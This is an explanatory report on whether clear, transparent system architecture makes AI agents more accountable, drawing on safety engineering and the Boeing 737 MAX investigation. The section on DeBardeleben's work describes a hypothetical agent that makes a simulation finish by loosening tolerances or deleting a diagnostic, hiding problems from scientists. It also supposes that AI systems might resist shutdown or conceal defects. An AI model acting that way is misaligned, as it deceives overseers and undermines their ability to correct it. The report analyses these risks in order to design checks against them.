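# Does transparent system architecture make AI behaviour more accountable? The evidence from safety engineering

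## The claim and its terms

System architecture is the division of a system into components, and the connections and permissions between them. Many engineers and regulators believe that AI systems, like other complex software, behave more accountably when their architecture is clear. This view matters more now that companies deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting through software tools. An agent can update a customer database, make a payment or hand part of its job to another agent, and somebody has to decide beforehand which of these it is allowed to do.

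The claim has three parts, which usually appear together. The first, structural design, is that a system should consist of distinct components with known jobs. The second, authority, is that it should be explicit who or what may decide, overrule or stop an action. The third, boundaries, is that people should be able to see and check where one component ends and the next begins. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, defines good delegation between people and AI agents as a series of decisions that covers the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with "clear specifications regarding roles and boundaries". The paper favours varying the structure with conditions, allowing a fixed hierarchy of checks when they are stable and calling for ad hoc escalation to a human when they are uncertain.

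Singapore has turned a similar idea into guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define checkpoints that require human approval. The guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, treats limits and permissions as design matters and has a separate part on allocating responsibilities inside and outside the organisation. A law firm's summary, CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, adds that each agent should have a supervising person or department that authorises its actions. The regulator updated the text on 20 May 2026 and added case studies of organisations that have applied it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates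 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Such case studies can show that a company is able to follow the advice, but that does not establish that its agents then do less harm.

### The vocabulary of structure

A hospital infusion pump, for example, pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In a simple design, software called the dosing module turns the prescribed rate into a motor speed, and an alarm monitors a flow sensor and sounds when the flow leaves a permitted range. A nurse types in the rate, starts the pump and comes when the alarm goes off. The nurse is one of three components in this system's architecture, along with the dosing module and the alarm. A keypad connects her to the dosing module, and a loudspeaker connects the alarm to her.

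A *component boundary* is the line across which one component may affect another only through stated inputs and outputs. The dosing module takes in a rate and a start command and puts out a motor speed. If the alarm can read the flow sensor but cannot write to the stored rate, an engineer who finds a wrong rate can rule out the alarm without reading its code. If both parts can write to the same memory, she can't rule it out that way, even if the manual's diagram shows them as separate.

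*Coupling* is the degree to which a change or fault in one component affects others. Suppose the dosing module and the alarm both look up the highest safe rate in the same drug table. If that entry is too high, the dosing module will accept a dangerous rate and the alarm will not sound. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because a single fault defeats several components. The dosing module and the alarm are therefore not independent safeguards, even if a diagram shows them as separate boxes.

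A *line of authority* is the stated order of who or what may decide, overrule or stop an action. On the pump, the alarm may stop the motor, only the nurse may restart it, and two nurses must consent to exceed the rate limit. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes rules of this sort that access-control software can enforce on AI agents. A person can delegate authority that holds only under certain conditions, expires at a set time, can pass from agent to agent only a fixed number of times, or requires several people to approve, as the two-nurse rule does. The paper also notes that limiting the resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do. This seems true of the pump too, since one permission setting can deny the alarm write access to the rate, but nobody could list every harmful thing a faulty alarm might do.

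According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), the record of a line of authority must state what the person authorised and under what conditions, not only that they delegated something. The line must also lead back to a human in a form that people can still interpret.

An architecture is *transparent* to the extent that the people concerned can see its components, boundaries and lines of authority and can check that the running system matches them. A design can be clear without being transparent, as when a manufacturer keeps a tidy pump design as a trade secret. Seeing the design is also easier than checking that a particular run followed it. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of a lottery. Anyone can understand the rule, but verifying that a computerised lottery has drawn its winner faithfully is exceptionally difficult. It requires a reliable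 *trace*, the recorded sequence of messages and actions from one run of a system.

### Accountability and its neighbours

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a single superior. After an overdose, the pump's manufacturer would be an actor and the medical device regulator a forum, provided that the regulator can demand an explanation, reject it and, for example, order a recall. Researchers on algorithms have widely adopted this definition, which is narrower than everyday use, where "accountable" can mean little more than "well behaved".

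Under this definition, neither transparency nor control alone counts as accountability, though people who make the claim about architecture tend to include both. Publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it, so a manufacturer that put every pump log on its website might still answer to nobody. The nurse's stop button gives her power over the motor, but no one explains anything when she presses it.

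Other definitions of accountability set different requirements, and Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) show in *Designing Accountable Systems* that the choice of definition affects what one would build. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg includes a right to punish an actor who fails to explain its conduct, but separates this from any right to punish the conduct itself. By that standard, a manufacturer that gave a frank account of a lethal design would have met its obligation. A management scheme known as RACI (responsible, accountable, consult, inform) requires exactly one accountable person for each decision. A hospital could satisfy RACI by writing a name in a spreadsheet, even if it had no forum. Bovens's definition is more demanding here because it requires both a forum and possible consequences, and the rest of this report uses "accountability" in that sense.

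Accountability also differs from several kinds of responsibility, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort out with categories that go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The pump separates them fairly cleanly:

- *Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The wrong table entry, the dosing module and the nurse's press of the start button can all pass it for the same overdose.
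- *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The nurse has a duty to check the rate. The dosing module has only a task, because a machine cannot owe anyone a duty.
- *Legal liability* means exposure to legal sanction, which often takes the form of paying compensation. Under strict liability a manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody proves that it did anything wrong.

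Moral responsibility is a further category in their scheme, and it overlaps with accountability because it includes being open to blame.

Liability is the concept people most often mistake for accountability. Kroll illustrates the difference with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A software subroutine crashed 37 seconds after launch, and the unit that measured the rocket's motion failed as a result. The guidance software then steered by the bad data it received, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The European Space Agency was clearly liable for the loss of about $370 million, but no individual or part of the development team had to answer for it directly. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault, but each group kept to its own part of the project. The clear division of labour evidently did not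 help, and may have hurt. Kroll still recommends more explicit structure, through governance that either makes leaders answer for the whole or spells out what each function must answer for. He also points out that the agency could still blame the development organisation as a whole, and did so in ways that significantly changed engineering practice.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it moves the burden from developers, owners and operators onto a thing that cannot be blamed. "Accountable AI" therefore has to be shorthand. If architecture makes AI behaviour more accountable, it does so by making some person or institution answer for it.

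### Four barriers in computing

Computers make accountability harder. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers they create, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since restated for machine learning.

The problem of *many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone answerable when many people contributed to an outcome. In software, no single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the code, the hardware or the interface between them. Machine learning adds models that one company trains and another builds into its product. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing the resulting harms a technical challenge that engineers can address.

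The barrier of *"bugs"* is the habit of treating errors as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. Machine learning developers have a better excuse than Nissenbaum's programmers had, because a statistical model is bound to make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is promised to be 94% accurate. As long as it meets that figure, its developers can call any missed tumour an expected error, and the patient can hold no one accountable.

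*Blaming the computer* means ending the inquiry at the machine. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a causal part but had no intent. *Ownership without liability* means claiming strong property rights in software while disclaiming any liability for what it does, usually in the licence terms.

Transparent architecture helps with some of these barriers much more than others. It helps most with the problem of many hands, because an investigator can rule out components one by one if the boundaries between them hold. It can help a little with bugs by showing whether a module departed from its specification, but not if the specification already allows for 6% errors. If the line of authority is recorded, an investigator could trace responsibility from the computer back to a person. Clear structure has no effect on a licence that disclaims liability, which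 only a court or a legislature can override.

### Prevention, attribution and answerability

Kroll writes that engineers have two established ways of keeping a system aligned with its goals. They can guarantee in advance that it will follow a rule, or they can keep records for a later audit. Neither makes anyone answer for what the system does, since records that people ignore do little for accountability. Any test of the claim therefore has to look for three separate effects. *Prevention* means that harmful behaviour happens less often or not at all. *Attribution* means finding which component or person caused an outcome, and on whose authorisation. *Answerability* means that an actor must in practice explain the outcome to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences.

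A pump can easily achieve one of these and miss the others. Suppose a pump has no memory but has a mechanical valve that caps the flow at 20 millilitres an hour. The valve prevents any software fault or keying error by a nurse from pushing the flow past the cap. But if a patient who needed 2 millilitres an hour received 15, nobody could reconstruct why, and nothing in the design would require the manufacturer to explain.

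A system could have a complete log instead of the valve. A nurse means to enter 2.5 but enters 25, and the patient receives ten times the prescribed dose. The log shows the key presses, the time and the nurse's login, and that no alarm sounded. Investigators can use it to establish within an afternoon who or what caused the overdose. But the log did not prevent the overdose, and if the hospital files it unread, nobody is held accountable.

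If the system has neither the valve nor the log, but a chief pharmacist must explain every overdose to a hospital board that can dismiss her, she is answerable from the first day. But she cannot tell the board what went wrong, and she had no means of stopping it. She may well become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

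These effects can reinforce each other. Bovens observes that actors who expect a hostile forum change their conduct beforehand, so answerability may lead to prevention. Kacianka and Pretschner describe work on data privacy that relies on a similar effect by making leaks easy to trace so that existing law can punish whoever caused them.

It is less clear how much attribution answerability needs. Kacianka and Pretschner call causality a prerequisite for accountability, but Bovens describes forums that hold a whole organisation to account so that they need not work out which official did what. Both can be right, because holding an organisation to account takes less causal detail than finding the specific fault. A regulator that wants the manufacturer to answer for the overdose has to connect it to the manufacturer's pump. It has to examine the inside of the pump only if it wants to know which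 module failed, or whether the nurse made the error. Fine-grained architecture therefore matters less for answerability than its advocates tend to assume, and more for repair.

No single kind of evidence covers all three effects. The last row of the table concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
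|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why a structure might help or hurt, and on what assumptions | Whether real systems meet the assumptions |
| Accident investigations | How boundaries and authority worked, step by step, in one failure | How often the same design prevented an accident |
| Statistics on software projects | Whether structure and defects vary together across many projects | Whether structure caused the difference, or who answered for the defects |
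| Experiments with people | Whether a change in a person's role or display changes what they notice and do | Whether the effect lasts through years of real work |
| Experiments with software and AI agents | Whether a change in structure alone changes the failures, or how easily people trace them | Answerability, since no forum sits in the laboratory |
| Incident reports | What deployed systems did, and with which permissions | How common such behaviour is; the reporting company also has an interest in the story |
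| Interviews and surveys | Who people believe must answer, and how they work around formal roles | Who would have to answer before a court or regulator |
| Safety cases and other assurance practice | What developers claim about a system, and on what grounds | Whether making the argument made the system safer |

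## Theoretical arguments for and against clear structure

People can describe, run and repair systems with thousands of interacting parts, even though nobody can keep track of all the interactions. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that this is possible because the interactions are uneven. Parts form clusters, the clusters form larger clusters, and a part affects others in its cluster far more than it affects anything outside. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the links between its subsystems are weak but too strong to ignore.

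His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

Heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* at a rate *r<sub>ij</sub>* for each degree of difference between them. The rate is large if the two cubicles share a wall within one room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they have no wall in common. If the rates are written in a grid, with the cubicles of each room next to one another, all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. In a system with such a grid, each subsystem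 behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

Clear structure helps engineers trace a fault to its source, but only until its effects spread through the system. Suppose somebody leaves a heater on in one room of a building. An engineer who checks an hour later finds one hot room and can ignore the rest. After a week the heat has spread everywhere, and she can't use the thermometers to find its source.

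Another of Simon's arguments bears on prevention, although he meant it to explain evolution. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever the phone rings, the piece being worked on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. He is interrupted just as often as Tempus but loses less work each time. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten blocks. Simon estimated that a watch takes Tempus about 4,000 times as long. Counting every part that each man has to fit brings the ratio nearer 2,000, which still supports the argument.

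None of this shows that any particular system is nearly decomposable. Simon thought such systems were common in nature but conceded that they are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems. He also allowed that the world may look orderly because people fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't. And he warned that an organisation's formal hierarchy "exists only on paper", since its members also deal with one another outside the lines of authority.

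*Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later writing, identifies non-linearity as another problem. In a non-linear system a small cause can have a large effect, so engineers cannot always ignore a weak link. Software is full of such links. In the infusion pump, for example, one misplaced decimal point in the drug table could kill a patient.

### Where to put the boundaries

Simon was mostly describing systems that already exist, but software engineers have to decide where the boundaries go. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed that the obvious choice can be a bad one. His test case was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting versions in alphabetical order.

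The usual design follows a flowchart. One module reads the text, another shifts the words, a third sorts the lines, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. Each module is small and has a well-defined interface, but the modules work directly on the same tables in memory, so they depend on how those tables store the text. In Parnas's alternative, *information hiding*, each module hides one design decision from the others. Only the storage module contains any detail of how the program stores text, and the other modules must call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. If the programmers later decide to pack the characters differently, they must change every module in the flowchart design but only one in Parnas's.

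The flowchart design also has distinct components with known jobs, which suggests that these are not enough. Parnas observed that the programs most often cited as problem systems were highly modular. He also concluded that a tidy hierarchy and a good division into modules are independent properties, so a program can have neat levels while every interface still exposes important design decisions.

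Parnas treated a module as "a responsibility assignment", which is the closest his paper comes to discussing accountability. One can infer that if each design decision sits in one module, and each module belongs to one group of programmers, that group can explain the decision. But Parnas was trying to make programs easier to change, and he did not study harm. A good programmer could also write his example system in a week or two, and he described the gain in comprehensibility as his own "subjective judgment".

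Information hiding is compatible with transparency, because a module hides its workings from other modules and an auditor can still read them. A serious difficulty is that a boundary may disappear when the program runs. Parnas pointed out that his two designs could conceivably produce identical running code, since an assembler may insert one module's instructions into another for speed. The boundary would still help the people who read and change the program, but it would not stop a fault from spreading. To contain faults, the running system has to enforce the boundary, for example by refusing writes from other components.

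### Counting the links

Without this enforcement, a company has many more links to watch. If any of its ten AI agents can message any other, there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 links. If one agent becomes the coordinator and the others can exchange messages only with it, there are 9. With 100 agents, the totals are 4,950 and 99.

If ten agents can all message each other and one issues a wrong invoice, an investigator has to consider nine agents that might have misled it directly. If the agents communicate only through a coordinator, she can start with a single link and read what passed along it. But every message then has to wait for the coordinator, and a faulty coordinator can mislead all the other agents.

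Now the company adds a shared notes file that all ten agents can read and write. The diagram gains ten lines, for a total of 19, and still looks tidy. But any agent may act on text that another leaves in the file, so all 45 pairs can interact again. Thirty-six of those pairs don't include the coordinator, and it won't see what they exchange through the file unless it checks the file too.

The company can fix this with permissions. If each agent can write only to its own page, and only the coordinator can read those pages, the number of links that matter returns to 9. If the agents need to read one another's notes, the company can record who wrote and who read each entry, which preserves attribution but doesn't prevent any interaction between agents. The number of lines on the diagram is a poor measure of how well an architecture separates its components, because one line to a shared resource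 can represent dozens of connections.

### Accidents as failures of control

The count also rests on the assumption that problems arise between two components at a time. Traditional hazard analysis rests on much the same assumption. Engineers take a system apart, estimate how likely each component is to fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list the conditions for this method to work. The components must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole system, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine in pairs. A list of the 45 pairs among ten components would miss an accident that involves three components at once, and ten components form 120 trios.

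NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its components worked as specified. Its software had to shut down the engines that slowed its descent as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated those signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) uses the Mars Polar Lander crash to argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its individual components. An investigator who checked the lander's components one by one would find no fault in any of them. The software requirements did not mention the false touchdown signals, so she would have to ask the people who wrote the requirements why they left them out.

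Leveson, an engineer at MIT, therefore treats accidents as failures of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), underlies her book *Engineering a Safer World* and STPA, the hazard analysis method the handbook teaches. In STAMP, a controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a model of that process's current state, and feedback to keep the model up to date.

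The handbook's main example is an aircraft's autobrake. Its goal is to slow the aircraft after a landing or an abandoned takeoff, and it acts by sending a brake command. Its model of the process records whether the aircraft has landed and whether the pilots have abandoned a takeoff. It gets feedback from switches that detect weight on the wheels and a sensor on the throttle levers.

In a normal landing, the pilots arm the autobrake during the approach. When the wheels touch the runway and take the aircraft's weight, the switches close and the model changes from "in the air" to "landed". The autobrake then sends the brake command. If the wheel speeds indicate a skid, the brake control unit pulses the brakes. The pilots watch all this and can disable the unit and brake by hand.

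Leveson and Thomas hold that a control action can be unsafe in only four ways, and they call the list provably complete:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the autobrake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | It sends no brake command after landing, although the pilots have armed it |
| The controller acts when it should not, or in the wrong amount or direction | It brakes during a normal takeoff, or brakes harder on one side |
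| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts braking too long after touchdown |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The analyst then works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The brake command might be missing, for example, because the aircraft landed so gently that the wheels carry too little weight to close the switches. The autobrake's model still has the aircraft in the air, so the autobrake does not brake, as designed. The pilots are supposed to take over if the unit malfunctions, but a fault warning light would stay off because nothing has broken. They need other feedback, such as a display showing whether the brakes are on. An engineer can find this gap from the design, before anyone builds the aircraft.

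Such an analysis supports accountability more directly than a list of components does. The diagram places each controller above whatever it has authority over, and a list of duties accompanies each one, so it is written down who was responsible for braking. Leveson and Thomas say that simply drawing the diagram can make some flaws "painfully obvious", such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component. They also warn that control does not guarantee obedience. An arrow from air traffic control to a pilot means only that the controller can send an instruction, which the pilot may miss or may rightly ignore to keep the aircraft safe.

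The handbook reports that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods had found, and more, at much lower cost. However, Leveson developed the method, and the handbook mostly refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for evidence. Finding more scenarios also does not show that STPA lowers the accident rate.

### Where authority should sit

A clear line of authority helps only if it puts authority in the right place, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have no right place for it. He developed his *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". A small local problem had become a crisis while the operators misunderstood what was wrong.

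Perrow blamed two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that components affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling*, in his sense, means that the system has so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can understand it.

The two properties require opposite forms of control. Interactively complex systems need local authority, because the people closest to a strange event are best able to work out what is happening and need freedom to try things. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because there is no time to confer and one team's improvisation may cause trouble for the next. In Perrow's view, a nuclear plant has both properties and so needs both arrangements, which no organisation can provide at once. He concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, or "normal".

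He also did not think more safeguards would help, because each one adds complexity. The booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal behind the first. Leveson and colleagues recount that the managers who approved the launch in cold weather relied partly on this backup. The second seal failed along with the first, so the backup did not protect the crew.

A group of researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous technology and rarely have accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described how, on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, authority moves to whoever has the relevant expertise when work speeds up. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. On this account, an organisation can switch between central and local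 control, and well-trained people resolve Perrow's dilemma every day. Cowley and Denyer (2016), in *The Safety Leadership Paradox*, still see a tension between the hierarchy that Leveson's approach implies and the improvisation that these researchers admire. They argue that failing to manage such tensions is a major cause of accidents.

Leveson and colleagues think both schools went wrong, and their case against Perrow is strong. He sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, although designs within an industry can differ greatly. The resulting predictions are poor. He placed aircraft in his most dangerous group and mining outside it, yet airlines have very few accidents and mining has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems simple because they had few accidents, which would make the argument circular.

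Leveson and colleagues also cite the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation in more than 60 years. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, there were many near misses, so the record could equally be due to luck.

They also argue, more usefully, that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers made the system nearly decomposable by dividing the sky into sectors that hardly interact and restricting how one sector hands an aircraft to the next. They also kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. But loose coupling is often less efficient, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to remove the slack that makes its system safe.

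The same critics also fault the high-reliability researchers, who picked organisations with good safety records and credited the practices they found there without checking whether organisations with bad records had the same practices. The organisations they picked were also unusual. Staff had nearly complete technical knowledge, the technology had changed slowly for decades, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this line of research, adds that the original studies covered subunits such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. Companies that deploy AI agents meet few of the conditions these organisations worked under. They often replace the underlying models, and nobody has anything close to complete knowledge of how the models work.

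On local authority, Leveson and colleagues note that operators have both prevented and caused accidents by breaking the rules. Usually, people can tell only in hindsight which a given violation will do. The seaman on the carrier avoids this problem because he can stop a landing but cannot order one, and with little other traffic around, a pilot who climbs away is nearly always safe. The same manoeuvre can be dangerous at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor the controller had enough information about the whole airport to prevent this, so the people who design the runways and procedures have to fix it.

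This suggests dividing authority by type of action, which would partly resolve Perrow's dilemma. Anyone nearby may stop the process, but only someone with an overview may start or change it. The infusion pump's alarm and the nurse already share authority in this way. The division depends on the process being safe to stop. If the pump is delivering a drug that keeps the patient's blood pressure up, a false alarm that stops the motor could kill him. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may also do more harm than if it had finished. Where stopping is dangerous, a clearer line of authority doesn't answer Perrow's objection.

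### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, describes ten limits of transparency as a route to accountability. For example, people who can see a system may not understand what they see or have the power to change it, and the system may change faster than anyone can inspect it. Ananny and Crawford conclude that accountability has to cover people and institutions as well as machines, because looking inside the machine is not enough.

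Their argument fits the control model well. One flaw that a control diagram can expose, according to Leveson and Thomas, is feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. Transparency supplies feedback, but a controller also needs a goal, a means of acting and a model of the process. A patient who can read the pump's log on a website has feedback but no means of acting. A regulator that can order a recall, but has no engineers who can interpret the log, has feedback and a means of acting but no usable model. If the pump does not display the actual flow, the nurse can press the stop button but has no feedback to tell her when she should.

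So Ananny and Crawford are right that transparency alone does not give anyone control. The claim about architecture still partly holds, because it calls for explicit authority as well as visible boundaries. But architecture can only settle who may act inside the system. It can record that the chief pharmacist must approve a change to the drug table, but a regulator's power to question the manufacturer and compel an answer has to come from law, contract or politics. Some researchers go further and argue that certain arrangements cannot be made accountable at all.

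### A component with nothing at stake

A more recent objection concerns the AI components themselves. A hospital that gives a nurse authority over a pump relies partly on the fact that she could lose her job for misusing that authority. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose. Its operators can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but he regards these as engineering adjustments because the prospect of them gives the agent no personal stake when it selects an action. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around it, a mismatch he calls *accountability asymmetry*.

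DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that revealed the problem. Either change would complete the task but conceal evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist who did this knowingly would have reason to fear discovery. Being better at predicting consequences would not necessarily stop the agent, because it might foresee that the change would hide a problem and make the change anyway if its deployment rewarded finished runs.

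DeBardeleben considers the reply that nobody expects an autopilot to answer for a crash, and that the law can simply hold the company liable. He agrees with much of this but worries that liability takes effect after the harm, unless the company turns it into controls that operate before the agent acts. Another possible reply is that future AI systems might come to care about their own survival or reputation, so penalties would deter them. He thinks this could backfire, because a system with something to lose might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

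The asymmetry does little damage to answerability, which always had to rest with a person or an institution. It weakens prevention by removing one source of restraint. The size of that loss is unclear, because the paper does not measure how much the fear of consequences restrains human operators and acknowledges that this pressure is often weak. A conscientious scientist would probably leave the diagnostic in place for reasons other than fear, and developers try to train similar dispositions into models.

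DeBardeleben's remedy is to add more structure, so that the process that proposes an action is not the only one that approves and audits it. In his scheme, one component drafts a change to the simulation, and a critic examines the draft and its supporting evidence. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval, and the component that carries out changes can reach only a restricted workspace. Later, an auditor reads the whole trace, looking for authority that has grown gradually. The audit matters because, as Simon's building illustrates, small effects across a boundary can add up over a period that no single inspection covers.

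The scheme works only to the extent that its components are independent. Models with similar training may share blind spots, much as programs written by separate teams have failed on the same inputs. DeBardeleben notes that a tool interface shared by all the components could compromise them together. He offers the scheme as a way to reduce risk and does not report a test of how much harm it prevents.

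## Accident investigations in aviation and automated driving

Accident investigators can compare the structure a company described on paper with the one operating at the time of the accident. Three cases are especially useful for judging the claim that transparent architecture makes behaviour more accountable. On the Boeing 737 MAX, almost nobody fully understood a powerful software function. Over Überlingen in Germany, two aircraft collided after a controller and an onboard warning system gave one crew opposite instructions. In Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car killed a pedestrian even though it was clear who was supposed to stop the car.

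### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and were mounted in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS reads the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It does this without any command from the pilots.

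Several safeguards were meant to prevent a fault in MCAS from causing a crash. The original version worked only at high speed and in turns that produced a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Pilots could cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had to approve the whole design. It delegated much of this work to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives, who were supposed to act for the regulator, not the company.

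The fullest account of how this worked in practice is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month inquiry. In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. An alert meant to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

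Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C of its requirements. Boeing had analysed the risks of revision C, which covered only high speeds. It added low speeds in revision D, and the FAA certified revision E. Boeing saw no need for another analysis because it had judged high speed to be the critical case.

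A second analysis, of what happens when parts fail together, missed the problem for a different reason. Boeing's engineers examined only the worst sensor failure, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. They had already classed that as catastrophic, so they did not revisit the analysis when they added MCAS. They therefore never analysed the milder failure that brought down both aircraft, in which one sensor gives false readings and the other still works.

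The probability calculation was also lenient. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. The analysis assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be at the relevant speeds and attitudes, so the system itself needed a failure probability of only one in ten thousand. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, this was not a standard way to show compliance.

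The crew was the last safeguard. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and Boeing assumed the same four seconds in its design. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. Without intervention, it would reach its 2.5-degree limit in about nine seconds. The review team could find no studies to support the four-second figure, and an airline pilot, unlike a test pilot, does not know what fault is coming. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents for years but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required it to.

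#### Why nobody saw the whole function

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. But many of the documents it received were revisions of those for the previous 737, organised by system, so MCAS was described partly under the stabiliser and partly under the flight control computer, and different groups of specialists read each part. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the documents what signals MCAS used or how much authority it had. Dividing the documents clearly by system helped to conceal a function that spanned several systems.

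Boeing also had reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous, since it wanted pilots of the previous model to fly the MAX without simulator training. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", according to minutes obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. They agreed to use the name MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorised representative approved the plan.

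The approval of the MCAS redesign shows that people can have formal authority over a decision without knowing enough about it. At about 8:00 on 30 March 2016, the MAX programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved the more powerful version of MCAS. At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. Everyone involved had the authority to do what they did, but according to the committee staff, even the chief project engineer did not fully understand what he had approved.

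Some Boeing employees came close to finding the fault. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, a colleague wrongly assured another representative that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty.

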